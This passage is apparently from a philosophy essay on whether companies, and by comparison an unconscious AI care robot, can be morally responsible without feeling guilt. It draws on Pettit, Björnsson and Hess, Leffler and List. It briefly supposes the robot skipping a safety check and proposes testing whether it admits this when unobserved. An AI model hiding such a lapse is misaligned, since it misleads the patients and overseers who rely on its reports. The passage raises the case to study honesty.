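Almost two hundred people died when the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* was lost in 1987. An inquiry found that the ferry company's safety procedures were terrible and that sloppiness ran through the whole organisation, but nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. Pettit uses the case to argue that we should also blame the company. But as with the responsibility gap for machines, the lack of anyone else to blame doesn't show that the company can be responsible.

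### Guilt that nobody feels

One reason to doubt that a company can be responsible is that it can't feel guilty. In *Corporate Crocodile Tears*, Björnsson and Hess (2017) reply that if companies can have beliefs and desires, they can also have something that does everything a moral agent needs guilt to do. They leave open whether this would be real guilt. A guilty person believes that she is to blame, keeps her attention on what she did, and is ready to accept criticism, compensate her victim and change her ways. She does these things because of the wrong itself, not because she expects to benefit from looking sorry.

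Their example is an imaginary chemical manufacturer called Acme, committed to making a profit and protecting the environment. A competitor claims that Acme's new production line is polluting a river. Acme investigates and finds that the line lacks certain safety measures and uses more solvent than it should. The board votes to accept that Acme is responsible. Acme then reprimands the managers who designed the line, hires a consultant to find out what went wrong, donates to environmental causes and starts preparing to clean up the river.

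Björnsson and Hess say all this could happen even if nobody at Acme thought the company had done anything wrong. Board members are supposed to vote from the company's point of view, using its goals and evidence, and staff often carry out policies they disagree with.

The story also fits a company that cares only about its reputation, since Acme acts after a public outcry and publicises its donations. Björnsson and Hess argue that a company's own transgressions can also move it directly, without it calculating the risk of sanctions. Acme would provide better evidence of this if it cleaned up a leak that only its own engineers knew about. We could test the care robot in the same way, by seeing whether it admits to skipping a check when nobody has noticed.

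They also consider the objection that guilt has to hurt. They think pain matters to an angry victim because it disrupts the wrongdoer and the wrongdoer wants to avoid it. When a company tries to change its values, the new ones conflict with habits and plans based on the old ones. This conflict is also disruptive, and the company has a motive to avoid it, so they think it can satisfy the victim's anger as well as pain can. That won't persuade anyone who agrees with Carlsson that a wrongdoer deserves to *feel* guilty, because the conflict can occur without anyone feeling it.

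More generally, Björnsson and Hess argue that a company that can do everything they describe does not also need experience to be responsible. They point out that a company can have something like Levy's global workspace, because it can spread information among its departments. But their argument begs the question against anyone who ties responsibility to feeling. Madva made the same objection to Levy's zombie argument. Björnsson and Hess acknowledge that some readers will see their conclusion as a reason to reject this way of understanding moral agency.

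Hess argues separately, in *Does the Machine Need a Ghost?* (2018), that companies can have and meet Kantian obligations without being conscious. Kant thought we should act only on principles that everyone could act on. Suppose a hospital has a policy of promising patients whatever will calm them, and breaking the promises on busy nights. If every hospital did this, patients would stop believing the promises, so the promises would no longer calm them. The hospital's ethics committee could notice this, and the hospital could drop the policy for that reason. The hospital doesn't seem to need any feelings of its own to do this. Kant called respect for the moral law a feeling, but he thought reason produces it, so Kantians may disagree about whether a company could have it.

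### Companies as zombies

Leffler, in *Zombies Incorporated*, thinks companies only mimic agents like us. He starts from how we may treat companies. He imagines a president who has to settle a wage dispute. A pay rise would satisfy the workers' desires exactly as much as refusing it would satisfy the companies', and nothing else depends on the decision. Leffler thinks the president should obviously side with the workers. Similarly, we may shut down a coal company that pollutes more than its fair share and spreads misinformation about the climate, but we may not kill a person who does as much damage.

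Leffler argues that if companies were the same sort of agents as humans, we would owe them more than this. He thinks we don't owe them more because they have no experiences. He also thinks that a mental state must be one its owner could experience, so companies don't really have beliefs or desires. This is why he calls them "zombie agents".

Leffler's view is more compatible with corporate responsibility than it sounds. The cases of the wage dispute and the coal company concern what we owe to companies, not whether we can blame them. Leffler says these arguments mostly don't bear on whether companies are moral agents, and he allows that a company with the right abilities could be an apt target for blame even though it feels nothing. Someone who thinks the care robot is an agent but not a moral patient could accept most of this.

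Leffler doubts that all actual companies have those abilities. He thinks we can still have good reasons to blame the ones that lack them, as a sort of bluff, much as parents scold a child for something she couldn't help. Criticism of a company may lead its managers to change how it behaves, or to set up an office that reviews its mistakes. The company would then be a little more like a real moral agent.

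We can bluff in this way without thinking the company is responsible. So if much of our blame for companies is a bluff, our blaming them is poor evidence for the first premise of the argument.

### The people inside

The bluff works because people in the company respond to criticism. A company may have no experiences of its own, but it consists at least partly of people who do. Semler, whose own case doesn't rely on groups, notes that someone who thinks moral agency requires consciousness could say that the company's agency arises from its members' consciousness. The care robot has no conscious members. List says that humans often *constitute* a group but typically only *cause* an AI system to be what it is.

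How much this matters depends on what the members have to do for the company. They don't seem to have to feel guilty on its behalf, since nobody in the Acme story has to feel guilty. The philosopher Stephanie Collins thinks a company can have moral emotions through its members. If she is right, companies do have experiences, and the second premise of the argument is false. Otherwise, the members' guilt isn't the company's guilt, and it's hard to see why the company would need it. The care robot's designers might also feel guilty about the skipped check, but they would feel guilty about their own part in it.

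Members also suffer when a court fines a company, because shareholders lose money and staff may lose their jobs. This may be why fining a company seems more like punishment than docking a robot's wages does. But many of these people did nothing wrong, and making them suffer isn't the same as making the company suffer. If punishment only required someone connected with the wrongdoer to suffer, a court could punish a robot by fining its manufacturer for the skipped check, since the manufacturer's shareholders would mind. But it would be odd to say that the court had punished the robot.

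A defender of corporate punishment could reply that a company's staff are part of the company, while a manufacturer isn't part of its robots. That is true, but it doesn't explain how the suffering of innocent staff could make the company a fit target for blame.

The members' understanding of harm is harder to do without. Acme can take the pollution seriously because its members understand why it matters if the water makes someone ill. Michael McKenna doubts that actual companies respond to a wide enough range of reasons to be morally responsible. Björnsson and Hess reply that a company can "richly employ human cognition without losing its own cognitive autonomy". This is a good reply for companies, but it doesn't apply to the care robot, which has no human minds to employ. Véliz could agree that Acme acts for moral reasons but say that it can do so only because its members know what pain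 is like.

The robot's designers also know what pain is like, and they could build much of that knowledge into the robot, but they have to do so in advance. If Acme causes a kind of harm that nobody foresaw, someone at the company can recognise it when it happens. If the robot causes such harm in the middle of the night, its designers probably won't be awake to recognise it.

The hospital could have a nurse review the robot's difficult decisions as they come up. She would then do for the robot roughly what Acme's staff do for Acme. But it would be natural to say that she and the robot were acting together, and the responsibility belonged to both of them or to the hospital. Philosophers have started to discuss whether a mixed group of humans and AI can be blameworthy. For example, a talk by David Storrs-Fox on this question opens the agenda for the University of Oxford's *Artificial Intelligence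 and Collective Agency* (2025) conference. Even if such a group can be blameworthy, that wouldn't show that the robot could be responsible by itself, because the group still has conscious members.

Suppose Acme gradually replaces its staff with zombies, which have no experiences but are otherwise just like the people they replace. The board goes on investigating, voting and cleaning up rivers as before. If the members' experiences never mattered to Acme's responsibility, Acme is as responsible as it was before. But if Véliz is right, once the last conscious employee leaves, nobody at Acme can see why it is bad to make people ill. We can't settle the question by looking at our practice of blaming companies, because every company we have ever blamed had conscious members.

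### Companies and machines compared

List thinks groups and machines are so alike that we can regard a group agent as a special case of artificial intelligence, with people as its hardware. On his account, an agent needs something that represents how things are, something that represents how it would like them to be, and the ability to act on both. Brains, computers and organisations could all provide these. He tentatively concludes that an AI system could be morally responsible under certain conditions, as a company can. He would consider giving such systems a *stronger* moral status if they became conscious, so he doesn't treat consciousness as a condition of responsibility.

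List also thinks a machine is more independent than a company because it has no people inside it. A company can't act unless some of its members do, so we may suspect that its responsibility is really theirs. Once a machine is running, it may need little or no help from anyone. He compares its designers to parents, who do a lot to shape their children but aren't normally responsible for what those children do as adults. He thinks people share responsibility for what a company or a machine does only if they carried out the act, authorised it or designed the system. The hospital authorised the care robot and the manufacturer designed it, but both may have been as careful as anyone could reasonably expect.

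This comparison works for adult children partly because we already think they can be responsible for themselves, but we are still asking whether the robot can be. Unlike a company, the robot has no people inside it, so its actions are harder to trace to anyone else, but there is also nobody inside it to supply an understanding of harm.

List wants regulators to let autonomous systems make high-stakes decisions only if engineers have built them to work as moral agents, or if someone has agreed to take on liability for what they do. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a comment on his paper, objects to both conditions. It argues that demanding moral machines is too much, given the technical difficulties and the other ways to check a system's quality. It also argues that an agreement about liability can plausibly fill a responsibility gap only if we already have independent grounds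 for holding the group that signs it responsible.

*Artificial agents among us* (Laukyte, 2017) makes a similar comparison but is mainly about rights. Laukyte argues that if an artificial agent meets the conditions that lead us to give rights to group agents, denying it similar rights would be inconsistent. We can't deny them because it isn't human, since companies aren't human either. To meet the conditions, the agent must be rational and interact with others, and we must be able to ascribe responsibility and personhood to it. But she counts an agent as rational if we can make sense of what it does *as if* it reasoned, whatever happens inside it. Véliz could agree that the care robot is rational in that sense and still deny that it understands anything.

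Laukyte notes that List and Pettit seemed to reject the comparison in their earlier work because they contrasted groups with a very simple robot. She has more sophisticated machines in mind, and List's later paper is much closer to her view.

### Is this a better argument than the Extension Argument?

The argument from companies avoids several of the Extension Argument's problems. It doesn't need the consequentialist premises, and it doesn't depend on whether experience affects what anyone does. The Extension Argument also compares machines with humans, who have experiences, so its defenders have to show that this difference is irrelevant. Defenders of the argument from companies don't have to do this, because companies apparently have no experiences of their own.

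But we can be less sure that companies are responsible than that people are. Hakli and Mäkelä argue that neither robots nor collective agents are morally responsible. Giving up the belief that people are responsible would be very hard, because we could never again blame anyone. Giving it up for companies would be much easier. We could still fine them, close them down and blame their managers, and we could treat expressions of anger at the company itself as figures of speech.

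A defender therefore has to explain why companies really are responsible, and the obvious explanations lead back to other arguments. If companies are responsible because blaming them does good, the argument depends on something like the Revised Responsibility Premise. If they are responsible because everyone blames them, it has the same problem as the argument from common practice, which implies that a sow could be responsible too. If they are responsible because they can recognise moral reasons and correct their mistakes, a defender could try to show directly that the care robot can do both, as Semler does for unconscious agents in general.

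Even so, the argument from companies seems somewhat stronger than the Extension Argument, because it starts from something people already blame and doesn't make responsibility depend on results. Companies also make it easier to believe that the agent we blame doesn't itself have to feel anything. But a company's members have experiences, so companies aren't examples of what the care robot would have to be, a responsible agent with no experience anywhere in it.
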